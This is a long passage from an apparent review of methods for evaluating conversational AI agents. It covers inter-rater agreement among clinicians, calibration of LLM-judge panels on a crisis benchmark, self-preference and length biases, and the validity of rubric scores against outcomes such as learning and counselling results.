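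Jafari and colleagues' evidence is too narrow to support their conclusion that better measurement can't resolve such disagreements, because it comes from three people rating broad factors on five-point scales. The DistressBench clinicians also graded replies about suicide and self-harm, and their agreement on whether a reply gave the right resources reached 0.771. Some disagreement about values probably remains however the question is worded. An expert who wants an immediate referral and one who wants to keep the person talking will disagree about which criteria to write, but both can tell whether a reply contains a phone number.

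**The question was vague.** This is the most likely main cause, because "safe" can mean several things at any point in a conversation. The clinicians weren't choosing at random, since by each clinician's own grading, the last replies they would send met 66.5% of the criteria and those they wouldn't send met 58.2%. They seem to have loosely applied standards of their own. Rein and colleagues plan to add worked examples for each rating and a way to settle disagreements, which would address both the vagueness and the lack of training.

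A direct test would have the same clinicians grade every turn twice, once with the general safety question and once with specific criteria such as "asks directly about suicidal thoughts". Repeating both after training would separate the effect of the criteria from the effect of training. None of these studies did this, so there is still no proof that clinicians can reliably grade every turn of a crisis conversation, where it is harder to agree on whether a person is safe than it is in tutoring to agree on whether the tutor gave away an answer.

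### Earlier attempts to rate every turn

The older studies mostly show the same pattern. Higgins and colleagues had three experienced customer-service agents annotate about 1,050 conversations with five automated systems. For each turn, the annotators chose one of nine labels, such as "Ignored Consumer" or "Ask for Confirmation", and gave a running quality score from 1 to 5. Average kappa was 0.68 for the labels and 0.52 for the score. The kappa for the score gave partial credit for near misses, which should have raised it, but agreement was still higher on the labels for four of the five systems.

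This is the closest comparison of specific and general questions, because the same people rated the same turns. Higgins and colleagues found that the specific labels alone often didn't show whether anything was wrong. For example, asking the customer to confirm a date is sensible if "next Wednesday" was unclear, but irritating if the customer has just picked the date from a menu. The researchers kept the less reliable quality score to tell these cases apart. A better label would have included the condition, for example "asks for confirmation of something the customer has already made clear".

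Crowdworkers giving general ratings have agreed less. For *What is wrong with you?*, three crowdworkers rated each chatbot reply in 119 written dialogues as disliked, somewhat liked or liked, with instructions to consider whether it was relevant and interesting. Alpha was 0.31. For *Empathic Conversations* (Omitaomu, Tafreshi and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers labeled 5,821 turns of conversations between people about distressing news stories. Alpha was 0.442 for whether the emotion was positive or negative and 0.274 for empathy, which the workers understood in different ways.

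Omitaomu and colleagues report alphas above 0.7 after filtering ratings by how far they deviated from the rest and changing the averaging method. Such filtering raises agreement whether or not the removed ratings were wrong, so the unfiltered figures are more trustworthy.

The main exception is the Amazon trial, where raters' scores for Response Quality, a general rating, correlated at 0.94, compared with 0.26 for Interaction Quality. The two figures come from different tasks, the first covering 950 turns and the second 700. Bodigutla and colleagues defined each point on the Response Quality scale by the user's goal, with 1 meaning the system failed to understand it, 3 that it partly satisfied it and 5 that it completely satisfied it. The goal is clear in a request like "Play the latest hits", so raters were judging something more specific than overall quality.

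Those two figures are also rank correlations, which aren't affected by a constant difference between raters, so 0.94 isn't comparable with the kappa of 0.68 for customer-service labels. The trial is good evidence that raters find it easier to judge one response than to keep a running score. It provides much less evidence about conversations where the goal is unclear or changes.

### Testing agreement on a new rubric

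A team can test its own rubric before relying on it:

1. Write a short decision rule for each criterion, with one example that just passes and one that just fails.
2. Train the raters on practice conversations that won't be part of the test.
3. Choose new conversations for the pilot, and include enough replies that are likely to fail.
4. Have at least two raters grade every reply separately, without seeing each other's verdicts or knowing which agent wrote it.
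5. Calculate raw agreement, kappa, AC1 and the share of fails confirmed for each dimension, and for any single criterion that matters a lot.
6. After any rewriting, repeat the test on conversations nobody has discussed.
7. Keep double-rating a sample of replies during the main study.

*Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) offers a good model for training raters. Its raters marked 16 yes-or-no behaviours in chatbot replies, such as contradicting something said earlier. For each group of behaviours, a rater first labelled three practice conversations. After each conversation, the rater saw an explanation of every error. Only raters who made errors on no more than one or two turns of the third conversation could continue. For *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of high-risk mental-health conversations, the researchers went through each clinician's practice ratings individually and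 explained the expected answers. Such training teaches raters one reading of the rubric, so high agreement afterwards doesn't show that the reading is right.

**Pilot size.** The number of judgements needed depends on how evenly the verdicts split between pass and fail. If half the replies pass and kappa is 0.60, 100 double-rated judgements give a margin of error of about 0.16. If 90% pass, the margin is about 0.28, and reducing it to 0.16 takes more than three times as many judgements. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a study of medical scans, used a published table to find that it needed 59 cases to test whether kappa was above 0.50. Fifty-nine is a reasonable minimum for one criterion with fairly balanced verdicts, but a pilot that grades every turn needs more because turns from the same session are not independent.

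Adding replies that are likely to fail takes less work than enlarging the whole pilot. Kappa then applies to the selected sample, so the team should also report how it chose the replies. Each rater should grade replies from every agent, so that one rater's extra strictness affects all the agents equally and mostly cancels out when the team compares them.

When experts disagree on a criterion, the team should first try rewriting it, because a vague word is the easiest fault to fix. If that doesn't work, the team can remove the criterion from the score. *TherapyGym* (2026), which grades therapy chatbots on a scale for cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), had two raters grade 20% of its data and dropped two dimensions with agreement of 0.35 or less, guided discovery and the application of CBT techniques. The remaining score is more reliable, but it omits much of what makes a conversation CBT.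 A team that drops a dimension should name it next to the score.

Another option is to settle each disagreement individually. In *K-Bench*, at least three clinicians rated each conversation. The researchers took the most common answer to each item and checked ties and other disagreements against the transcript. This produces one final answer but doesn't make the original ratings more reliable, so the team should also report how well the raters agreed before the review.

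If experts disagree because they have different priorities, it is better to report their scores separately. If one psychiatrist puts safety first and another puts engagement first, the average of their scores may describe a reply that neither would want.

**Averaging several raters.** When disagreements are mostly random, averaging helps a lot. If one rater's reliability is r, the reliability of the average of k raters is:

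**k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)**

With three raters and a one-rater reliability of 0.40, this is 1.2 ÷ 1.8, or 0.67. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) reports both kinds of figure for four raters who graded models' behaviour day by day. For the stage at which a model recognised the problem, the ICC was 0.820 for one rater and 0.948 for the average of four. For the least reliable measure, the figures were 0.512 and 0.807. An evaluator has to check which figure a paper reports, because the figure for the panel's average would be far too high for a study that uses one rater per conversation.

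Averaging doesn't remove a bias that the raters share, and averaging a few raters doesn't make a very unreliable question reliable. By this formula, the average of the three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study would have a reliability of only 0.22 to 0.56, depending on the factor. If we treat the kappa of 0.03 for DistressBench's turn safety ratings as the reliability of one clinician, the average of three would have a reliability of about 0.08, and reaching 0.67 would take about 65 clinicians for every reply.

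## Using language models as judges

Scoring the 25 models on DistressBench required more than half a million verdicts, far more than clinicians could give. Rein and colleagues therefore had LLM judges apply the rubrics and checked the judges' verdicts against the clinicians' grades.

### Setting up a judge

Each DistressBench judge receives the whole conversation, the rubric and some background, such as the user's age group. Its instructions tell it to grade the last reply on substance, not phrasing, and to count a partly met criterion as not met. The judge returns a yes or no for each criterion, with a one-sentence reason. The reason doesn't affect the score, but people can read it later.

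Other judges receive different inputs. In *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026), the judge also receives a profile of the user, because it has to predict whether that user would be satisfied. The judge that Gong and colleagues use for medical interviews grades the whole conversation, since a doctor may ask an expected question at any point.

The DistressBench judges grade all the criteria for a reply in one call. With about ten criteria and three judges, that means 3 calls per reply instead of about 29. However, a good impression on one criterion may affect the verdict on the next, despite instructions to treat them independently. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) uses a separate judge for each dimension and combines the verdicts into one outcome with fixed rules. A team can change those rules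 without changing the judges. Its judges all take their facts from one shared store, so two of them can't check the same conversation against different information.

Yes-or-no verdicts give model judges and people fewer ways to disagree than scales with a middle option. In *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026), a study of spoken dialogue, the judge and the experts could answer "yes", "partly" or "no", and the experts chose "partly" 40% less often than the judge. A longer scale can still work if the judge reaches a score through a series of narrower decisions. The satisfaction judge first decides whether a reply is good enough for the user, which separates scores of 3 and 4, and then decides how good or bad it is.

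Taking the majority verdict of DistressBench's three judges protects against one judge's slips, which do happen. In 48 of 161,550 responses, a judge graded the whole rubric twice in one answer, and its two verdicts differed on 47 of the 347 criteria involved. These were malfunctions, so this rate of disagreement may not apply to ordinary responses. A majority vote can't correct a mistake that most of the judges share.

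Some judges compare two conversations instead of scoring one. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) tries both methods, including a version in which the judge compares short snippets and the conversation with more winning snippets wins. *RankJudge* (2026) tests judges on pairs in which the worse conversation contains exactly one flawed reply. The judge must choose the better conversation and name the turn with the flaw, so researchers can check whether a correct choice was based on the actual flaw.

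### Calibrating a panel against clinicians

Rein and colleagues chose their judges in five steps:

1. They drew 75 conversations, about a tenth of the benchmark, with at least three from each kind of crisis.
2. They took the grades that the three clinicians had given to four models' replies to these conversations.
3. They took 15 candidate judges and listed every possible panel of three. There are (15 × 14 × 13) ÷ 6 = 455.
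4. They compared each panel's majority verdicts with each clinician's and averaged the three values of Cohen's kappa.
5. They picked the panel with the highest average and froze it.

The winning panel was Claude Opus 4.8, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with an average kappa of 0.732. Because it was the best of 455 panels, its score was probably partly due to luck on these particular conversations. To measure this, the researchers took each of the 75 conversations in turn, chose the best panel on the other 74 and tested it on the one left out. The held-out kappa was 0.726, so luck explains very little of the result.

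The choice of panel made very little difference. The runner-up scored only 0.001 below the winner, and the panel ranked 308th still reached 0.718. Without the disclaimer criteria, the winner would have ranked 14th, though only 0.002 behind the new leader. The calibration is therefore good evidence that the winning panel applies the rubric much as the clinicians do, but not that it is the best panel available.

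Leaving conversations out in this way tests the choice of panel, but a team can also fit the wording of its instructions too closely to the calibration set. *MedRoundsQA* (2026), a test of medical consultations, guards against this. Three resident physicians labelled 300 dialogues. The researchers adjusted the judge's instructions on 100 of them, then tested the frozen wording on the other 200. The best judge, GPT-4o, agreed with the physicians' majority about 88 to 90% of the time on whether a diagnosis was correct. A team that writes its own instructions and also chooses among many panels needs both safeguards.

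### Why the panel is not more expert than the clinicians

The panel's kappa with the clinicians (0.732) is higher than the clinicians' kappa with each other (0.640). A majority of three has an advantage over a single rater, so the higher kappa doesn't show that the judges are better at the task than the clinicians.

Suppose half the replies meet a criterion, and each clinician gives the right verdict 90% of the time, with independent mistakes. Two clinicians agree when both are right or both are wrong:

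**0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, which is a kappa of 0.64**

Now take three judges who are exactly as accurate as the clinicians. Their majority is right more often than any one of them:

**0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972**

That majority agrees with a single clinician about 88% of the time, for a kappa of 0.76. A panel of judges no better than the clinicians could therefore score higher than the real panel did. Real mistakes aren't independent, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show that the comparison favours the panel. The researchers also chose the panel for its agreement with these three clinicians, who were not chosen for agreeing with each other.

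Rein and colleagues themselves make the point about averaging, and they don't claim that the panel is more expert. A fairer test would compare one judge with one clinician, or the panel with the majority vote of three other clinicians.

### Scoring again with different judges

To test whether the results depended on the panel, the researchers had the 308th-ranked panel, made up of three other models (Gemini 3.5 Flash, Mistral Large and GPT-5.6 Luna), grade one set of answers from all 25 models. The rank correlation between the two leaderboards was 0.996, no model moved more than two places, and the top five stayed in the same order.

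The scores changed more than the ranking. The new panel's scores were 0.045 lower on average, and the median model's score fell from 0.714 to 0.666. If a company required a score of 0.70 before release, the median model would pass with the old panel and fail with the new one. A pass mark is therefore meaningful only for the panel used to set it, even if the ranking stays the same when the judges change.

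Meta developed both Muse Spark 1.2, the top model on DistressBench, and Llama 4 Maverick, the most lenient of the three judges. Equal leniency towards every model doesn't change the ranking, but extra leniency towards Meta's models could.

The researchers removed each judge in turn and rescored the models made by that judge's developer. With only two judges left, both have to mark a criterion as met, so every model's score falls. The fall is larger when the removed judge was lenient. The researchers therefore measured the normal fall for each judge on the 14 models unrelated to any of the three judges.

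| Judge removed | Average fall for unrelated models | Fall for the developer's own models |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.076 | 0.047 to 0.069 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.061 | 0.062 to 0.063 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.023 | 0.019 to 0.022 |

No family's scores fell clearly further than the others', as they would have if a judge had favoured its own family. Using one average fall for all three judges would have made it look, wrongly, as if Muse Spark 1.2 benefited from the Meta judge.

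A second check gave the same result. The researchers estimated how lenient each judge was and how good each model was, then compared the score each judge gave itself with the score those estimates predicted. Llama 4 Maverick's scores across all models were 0.075 higher than average, but it scored itself slightly lower than predicted. Claude Opus 4.8 scored itself 0.012 higher than predicted, which is within the normal variation.

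*Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark of long dialogues, also found no reliable favouritism. Its three judges differed in leniency but ranked the models almost identically, and the extra credit they gave models from their own family was 0.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) did find favouritism in medical evaluation. Its judges see eight models' conversations side by side, score each on five scales from 0 to 5, and rank them by overall clinical judgement. Broad scales and overall rankings may leave more room for favouritism than yes-or-no criteria do, so a team that uses them should check its own judges for it.

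None of these checks can detect a preference that all the judges share. If every judge on both panels overrated the same style of reply, the two leaderboards would still agree.

### Where judges do badly

*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* introduces UPHELD, a collection of several hundred dialogues between people, written by professional scriptwriters, with more than 36,000 human ratings of over 10,000 individual turns. Both language-model judges that had no reference answer and older automatic measures were unreliable when checked against the experts. Combining several judges and other signals raised the correlation with human ratings by about 30% in relative terms, so a correlation of 0.30 would become 0.39.

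UPHELD differs from DistressBench in two ways that probably matter. Its dialogues contain no AI agent, and its judges had no reference answer. A rubric written for one conversation largely serves the same purpose as a reference answer, because the judge can learn from it what an expert would want in that conversation.

*MEDAL* (Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie, 2025) tested six language models as judges of everyday chatbot conversations in six languages. Given the same guidelines as the human annotators, the judges decided whether the chatbot showed any of eight faults in each whole conversation and gave an overall grade from 1 to 5. The rank correlation between their overall grades and the human ones ranged from 0.30 to 0.47.

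The judges were good at recognising faultless conversations but much worse at finding faults. Mendonça and colleagues measured this with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a judge finds most of the real faults and raises few false alarms. For failures of empathy, common sense and relevance, even the best judges scored below 0.4, while the human annotators did clearly better. In one conversation, the user asked for recent data on religious trends, and the chatbot asked whether the user had seen any. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the conversation 5 out of 5 and praised its relevance. A human gave it 3.5 because the chatbot never answered the question.

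These judges are now old, and newer ones may well do better. But GPT-4.1 helped select the faulty conversations, so the test probably over-represents faults that a language model can spot.

**A judge can score consistently and still be wrong.** Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, tested newer judges on 18 counselling sessions in Japanese, with AI models as both counsellor and client. From a panel of fifteen counselling experts, eight to ten graded each session from 1 to 5. Four judges graded each session three times, with a separate call for each of five qualities. Three were empathy, partnership with the client and overall quality. The other two, encouraging the client's arguments for change and softening the arguments against it, come from motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps clients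 find their own reasons to change.

In the table, repeatability is the single-run ICC averaged over the five qualities, calculated from the published figures. Distance is the average gap between a judge's score and the experts' average. The last two rows show overall grades for the same AI counsellor, first with a one-line instruction and then with a structured procedure.

| | Experts | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
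|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | – | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Distance from the experts | – | 1.04 | 1.21 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Overall grade, one-line instruction | 2.39 | 4.61 | 4.72 | 4.03 | 4.44 |
| Overall grade, structured procedure | 3.22 | 4.14 | 4.92 | 3.97 | 3.97 |

GPT-5.5's scores were more repeatable than Claude Opus 4.8's but much further from the experts'. All 36 of its empathy scores for the sessions with a structured procedure were 4, while the experts' averages for those sessions were about 3.2 and 3.1. Running a judge several times measures its consistency but not its accuracy.

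All four judges gave higher overall grades than the experts, by 1.17 to 1.93 points. This might only mean that the experts use the scale more strictly, but the difference in ranking is harder to explain that way. The experts clearly preferred the sessions with the structured procedure, while GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 graded the one-line version about half a point higher, and Claude Opus 4.8 graded it very slightly higher. Only Gemini agreed with the experts about which version was better, although its grades were the furthest from theirs on average. In explaining their grades, the judges often praised a respectful tone, a tidy structure and quick planning, while the experts complained about directive counselling and shallow reflection of the client's feelings.

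With 18 sessions, the exact figures are uncertain, and individual experts agreed poorly with each other (single-expert ICCs of 0.20 to 0.26 on four of the qualities). Averaging the experts' scores makes them much more reliable for those four qualities, but they remain unreliable for the fifth, softening arguments against change, where the single-expert ICC was 0.03. The simulated clients rarely resisted, so there was little for anyone to grade, and the difference between the judges' and experts' scores on that quality means very little.

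**Comparing groups and grading sessions.** A judge that grades single sessions poorly can still rank groups of sessions correctly, because random errors cancel in an average. Gou (2026), in *Psy-Chronicle*, had GPT-4o and two psychology experts grade 100 whole sessions from each of two collections of synthetic counselling. Within each collection, GPT-4o's grades correlated with the experts' at 0.45 to 0.57. GPT-4o ranked the two collections in the same order as the experts, but guessing would produce that order half the time.

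GPT-4o also gave nearly every session close to full marks. In one collection, its average scores for basic quality had a standard deviation of 0.09, compared with 0.38 for the experts, so it would be little help in finding weak sessions. The evidence for using a judge to compare groups of sessions is somewhat better. In *CIRCLED* (2026), a dataset of image-search dialogues, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.65 with people's on single sessions, and it ranked all four sources of dialogue in the same order as people did. However, averaging doesn't cancel a preference that a judge applies every time, as the Japanese sessions show.

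### Which questions suit a judge

The clearest difference between the successes and the failures is how specific the question is. In the Japanese study, all four judges agreed with the experts that the counsellor with the one-line instruction was worst on empathy, partnership and encouraging change. On overall quality, only one judge still ranked that counsellor last. GPT-5.5 also gave it the highest score for softening arguments against change, the quality on which the experts themselves barely agreed. In *MedMT-Bench* (2026), a test of long medical conversations, the judge answers yes-or-no questions about the last reply, such as whether the model worked out that "gentle collagen booster" referred to a skincare ingredient mentioned earlier. The judge agreed with people 91.94% of the time, and detailed criteria like this one substantially improved agreement.

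The yes-or-no format isn't enough by itself. MEDAL's judges also answered yes-or-no questions about faults, but a question like "does the chatbot lack empathy?" leaves what empathy requires up to the judge.

Agreement with experts also depends on whether the judge has to find some content or decide whether the agent did something well enough. In DistressBench, the panel's kappa with the clinicians was 0.845 for giving the right resources, 0.575 for compassion and 0.488 for identifying the distress. The clinicians also disagreed among themselves about compassion and identifying distress, so the lower agreement is partly due to the inconsistent standard the judges had to match. This explanation is weaker for MEDAL, where people found faults that the judges missed.

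Judges can sometimes grade an agent's manner if the rule names a behaviour. SIT-Eval's judge was always right about whether a tutor had responded to a student's emotion. But the tutors in that trial had been told to keep or break the rule, and a deliberate failure is probably easier to spot than a half-hearted attempt at sympathy.

Whether a judge scores one turn or a whole session doesn't by itself explain how well it does. UPHELD's judges did badly on single turns, while other judges have done well on whole conversations with a clear purpose. In *Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants* (2026), GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini reached a kappa of 0.68 with human annotators, who averaged 0.65 with each other. The test had only 37 conversations, and the other four judges did worse than the human annotators.

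Some properties of a whole conversation may still be harder for a judge to score. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents, compared its judge with people on 360 dialogues. Agreement (kappa) was 0.70 on whether a dialogue sounded natural and 0.51 on whether it was coherent. The researchers attribute the lower agreement on coherence partly to the difficulty of following the logic of an entire dialogue.

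*ToolTurns* comes closest to testing one judge on both parts of a dialogue and whole dialogues. The judge's agreement with people, measured by kappa, was 0.68 when it decided whether the agent had completed a task and 0.53 when it rated five aspects of the whole dialogue. But task completion was a yes-or-no decision, while the five aspects were rated on five-point scales, so the difference in agreement may be unrelated to the amount of text judged.

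The comparison of last-turn and any-turn credit in DistressBench also can't show whether the judges made more mistakes when they had to search the whole conversation, because the clinicians had graded only the last reply.

Shil and Samui compared SKG-Eval, their method of tracking an agent's claims from turn to turn, with a judge that graded whole sessions. The judge gave Llama-3-70B 0.994 and Gemma-4-31B 0.954, while SKG-Eval gave them 0.741 and 0.756, reversing their order. Shil and Samui report that the judge penalised gradual contradictions less than SKG-Eval did. This is a plausible weakness, but comparing two automatic methods can't show which one is right.

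A proper test would keep the judge and the criteria the same and change only how much the judge grades at once. Experts and the judge would each grade every reply and then the whole session. Researchers could easily vary the length using the method in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, which cuts eight-turn conversations to six, four and two turns. The shorter versions remain valid because no turn depends on a later one.

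Without such a test, a team that uses a judge on whole sessions should ask narrow questions and require the judge to name the turn each verdict is based on. In the headache conversation, the team could ask, "After the user mentioned the blood thinner, did the agent say not to take ibuprofen, and in which reply?" A person can check the answer in seconds, whereas "Did the agent handle the medicines safely?" could be answered with a general impression.

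## Checking whether the score measures dialogue quality

*Validity* is the extent to which a score measures the quality it is meant to measure. A score can lack validity even if an LLM judge agrees with the experts on every criterion. For example, if the headache rubric had criteria only for clarity and politeness, raters would agree easily, but an agent could get full marks while recommending ibuprofen to someone on a blood thinner.

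Evidence for validity comes in several kinds, and a rubric can do well on one and badly on another.

| Question | Usual name | How to test it on the headache rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Do the criteria cover the skill? | Content validity | Ask doctors who haven't seen the rubric what a good agent would do, and look for anything the rubric omits |
| Does the score follow an expert's overall judgement? | Convergent validity | Have doctors rank the conversations without the rubric, and compare the order |
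| Does anything irrelevant affect the score? | Construct-irrelevant variance | Give the same advice in half the words, and see whether the score changes |
| Does the score predict what happens to the user? | Criterion validity | Find out whether users of high-scoring agents are less likely to take the ibuprofen |

*APeB* (2026), a benchmark for personalised agents, argues that agreement between raters does not verify that rubric scores reflect success at the task. Researchers often report agreement as if it settled whether the scores measure dialogue quality.

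### Do the criteria cover the skill?

Rein and colleagues report that the clinicians' ideal replies in DistressBench scored 98.7%, so the models cannot have lost marks because the criteria were impossible to meet or contradicted each other.

The criteria may still be the wrong ones. If a rubric left out asking about pills in the house, an ideal reply written to fit it could leave that out too and still get full marks. The models answered without seeing the rubric, so the ten-point gap between the ideal replies and the best model's replies doesn't measure a difference in skill. A real human baseline would need replies from clinicians who hadn't seen the rubric either.

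The researchers did rule out the concern that a judge favoured text like its own. One of the three judges was a Google model, and a Google model had drafted 659 of the ideal replies, but the replies that clinicians wrote from scratch scored slightly higher (99.5%) than the drafted ones (98.6%).

In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) compared physicians' replies to HealthBench questions with deliberately poor replies, which a model wrote by following the rubric for an unrelated question. The physician's reply scored higher on the expert rubrics only about 60% of the time. The researchers see this as a reason to doubt that physicians' replies are a gold standard. It could equally mean that the rubrics miss some of what physicians do well, or that the poor replies weren't very poor.

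### Interventional transfer

A language model can write rubrics far more cheaply than experts can, and Skalnes and colleagues wanted to know whether such rubrics measure the same thing as the experts' own. They reasoned that if two rubrics do, editing a reply to satisfy one should also raise its score on the other. They call the test *interventional transfer*:

1. Grade a model's reply with both the generated rubric and the expert one.
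2. Have the model edit the reply as little as possible so that it passes every criterion in the generated rubric.
3. Grade the edited reply with the expert rubric.
4. Divide the net gain in expert criteria passed by the number that the original reply failed.

Suppose a reply passes six of ten expert criteria and the edited version passes seven. The transfer is the gain divided by the number of criteria the original reply failed, so (7 − 6) ÷ 4, or 25%. The researchers also ran the test in reverse, editing the reply to fail every generated criterion and counting the expert criteria it no longer passed. They then repeated both tests with the two rubrics swapped.

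One experiment used 105 HealthBench questions, replies by GPT-5.6 Terra, and rubrics generated by three models. Replies changed to fail the generated rubric also failed 55 to 70% of the expert criteria they had passed before. Changing replies to pass the generated rubric barely raised their scores on the expert rubric. Only the rubrics by Opus 5 produced a gain distinguishable from zero, which was 11%.

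The usual checks on a generated rubric compare its wording with the expert rubric's or correlate the two rubrics' scores. These checks did not reveal this difference, and all three generators got middling results on them. The asymmetry probably arises because a strong model already meets the obvious criteria, which any rubric will contain. The criteria it still fails are more specific, and for those the generated rubrics resembled the experts' less closely.

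On this evidence, a developer can use a generated rubric to notice that an agent has got worse, but shouldn't expect training an agent to satisfy the rubric to make it better by the experts' standard. The first conclusion needs some caution, because a reply edited to fail every criterion in one sensible rubric will probably fail most others. When the researchers edited replies for one criterion at a time, the link between the generated and expert criteria was weaker, though breaking a generated criterion still affected the expert criteria more often than fixing one did. About half of the edits that broke a generated criterion didn't make the reply fail any more expert criteria, while 82 to 87% of the edits that fixed one didn't make it meet any more.

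The method also treats the expert rubric as correct. A generated criterion that leads to no improvement on the expert rubric may still describe something useful that the experts forgot.

### Does the score follow an expert's overall judgement?

The best evidence on whether DistressBench's score measures dialogue quality comes from the abandoned per-turn ratings, which include whether the clinician would send the reply. Rein and colleagues compared each of the 492 ratings of last replies with the share of criteria that the same clinician had marked as met.

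The rubric score is only weakly linked to whether a clinician would send the reply, as the earlier figures of 66.5% and 58.2% suggest. Given one reply that a clinician would send and one that a clinician wouldn't, the first has the higher score 63% of the time, while chance would give 50%. Replies rated unsafe met 47.5% of the criteria, compared with 63.5% for those rated safe. Among replies to the same conversation graded by the same clinician, the correlation between the score and whether the clinician would send the reply was 0.28, so the score accounted for about 8% of the variation.

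These figures could be too high because the same person gave both ratings, which would raise the correlation. They could also be too low, because the clinicians barely agreed with each other about which replies to send, and a rating that unreliable can't correlate strongly with anything. Rein and colleagues therefore advise reading the score as the share of criteria met, not as the quality of care. They plan a new study in which clinicians give overall judgements of replies matched for length.

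The researchers also asked 22 of the models to compare their own reply, which had failed a criterion, with the clinician's ideal reply and judge which was better overall. The models weren't told which was which. They preferred the ideal reply in only about 10% of cases. When it was replaced with another model's reply that met the criterion, they preferred that reply in 34% of cases. Most could identify the reply that met the criterion once they were told the criterion, so they understood it but didn't think it made the reply better. The study doesn't settle whether the models or the clinicians are right. Clinicians who hadn't seen the rubric could make the same blind comparison, which would be a much better test of whether its criteria matter.

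Some teams use language models for the overall judgement because experts are expensive. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), four models rated 50 emotional-support conversations without a rubric, and their average rating correlated at 0.748 with the rubric score. This shows that the score isn't specific to one judge, but not that it follows human judgement, because the models may share biases that people don't have.

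### Length and other irrelevant influences

Longer replies tend to score higher on DistressBench. Among replies to the same conversation, the correlation between score and the logarithm of reply length was 0.43. Muse Spark 1.2, the top model, wrote a median of 747 words, compared with 320 for the models overall. When Rein and colleagues removed the average effect of length from every score, Muse Spark 1.2 fell from 0.884 to 0.777 and from first place to seventh.

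Removing everything associated with length also removes some of the real advantage of more useful replies. A reply that names a crisis line, works out a plan for the night and asks whether the person has the means to hurt themselves will be longer than one that only sympathises, and it should score higher. Seventh place is therefore probably too low. Rein and colleagues make this point and present the adjusted ranking only as a check.

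However, the correlations for individual dimensions suggest that useful content isn't the whole explanation. If longer replies scored higher mainly because crisis lines and safety plans take up space, length should correlate most strongly with the score for actionable resources, but that correlation was only 0.19. The highest was 0.40, for compassion. Expressing sympathy takes words too, but a longer reply also has more chances to include a sentence that a judge will accept as compassionate. None of the rubric's seven dimensions gives credit for brevity, although someone in crisis may well not read 747 words.

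When the same model answered the same conversation three times, its longer replies still tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.26), so length and score are not linked only because better models write longer replies. Length made practically no difference to the scores for avoiding harm and avoiding moralizing, which is expected because a reply meets those criteria by leaving something out.

To separate the effect of padding from that of content, editors could shorten each reply without removing any advice, lengthen another copy without adding any, and have the judges grade all the versions. Any change in score would come from length alone. An evaluator who can't do this should at least report the ranking with and without an adjustment for length, as Rein and colleagues do.

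Training an agent on a score can weaken the link between that score and quality, so a validity check made before training doesn't guarantee that the score is still valid afterwards. Zhang and colleagues adjusted their automatic scores for role-playing sessions to match human ratings, then used the scores to train a model in two ways. One version scored clearly higher on the automatic measure (4.46 against 4.28), but human raters scored the two almost the same (3.35 against 3.37). The higher-scoring version had practised in new conversations and been rewarded according to the score, so it had more opportunity to learn what raised the score.

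### From rubric scores to learning

Tutoring is a good place to test whether scores predict outcomes, because students can take an exam. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 studies of language-model tutors and classified each by the strongest evidence it offered about learners.

| Evidence | Studies that reach at least this level |
|---|---|
| A component or a single reply works as intended | 88 |
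| The teaching is of good quality | 76 |
| The student does better at the task or engages differently | 27 |
| Real students learn more | 10 |
| They can apply it to new material, or still know it later | 1 |

Rubric scores for a tutor's replies belong on the second level. Most studies go no further, and only ten measured whether anyone learned. Many of the papers were about something else, such as modelling what a student knows, so not measuring learning isn't always a failing. But even among the 62 studies of tutors with an explicit teaching strategy, only those ten measured it.

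Adak and colleagues conclude that language-model tutors can teach, depending on how the teaching is structured, whether students engage, and when and how researchers test them. In a five-month trial in high schools, students whose practice problems adapted to their progress did better on an unaided final exam than those who got a fixed sequence. In another study, a conversational tutor increased students' engagement, and so would presumably have scored well on an engagement rubric, but it did not significantly improve short-term learning compared with reading.

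The review counts how often researchers measured learning, but it doesn't estimate how well rubric scores predict learning. The ten studies also differ too much in subject and method for a simple average. The relationship between teaching scores and learning is therefore mostly unmeasured, so the review doesn't show that the scores are wrong.

### Affirmation and distress in counselling

In counselling, researchers have linked particular behaviours to session outcomes. *Beyond Reflection* (Inaba, 2026) analysed 6,589 hour-long text sessions in Japanese between professional counsellors or trainees and people playing clients. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each of the counsellors' 306,495 messages with one of 11 strategies and rated the client's distress from 0 to 3 throughout. The outcome measures were the change in average distress from the first half of the session to the second, and a rating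 out of 100 by the person playing the client.

Affirmation, meaning praise for the client's strengths or efforts, had the most consistent link with good sessions. It made up 9.9% of counsellors' messages in the best-rated third of sessions and 6.5% in the worst-rated third. Its correlation with the change in distress was −0.201, so distress tended to fall more when counsellors affirmed more.

Reflection, which means putting the client's feelings into words, is a core skill in motivational interviewing. It was slightly more common in the best-rated sessions but had no clear link with falling distress. A team might therefore keep a criterion for reflection if it validated its rubric against client ratings, but drop it if it used distress. The two outcomes were only modestly related (−0.269).

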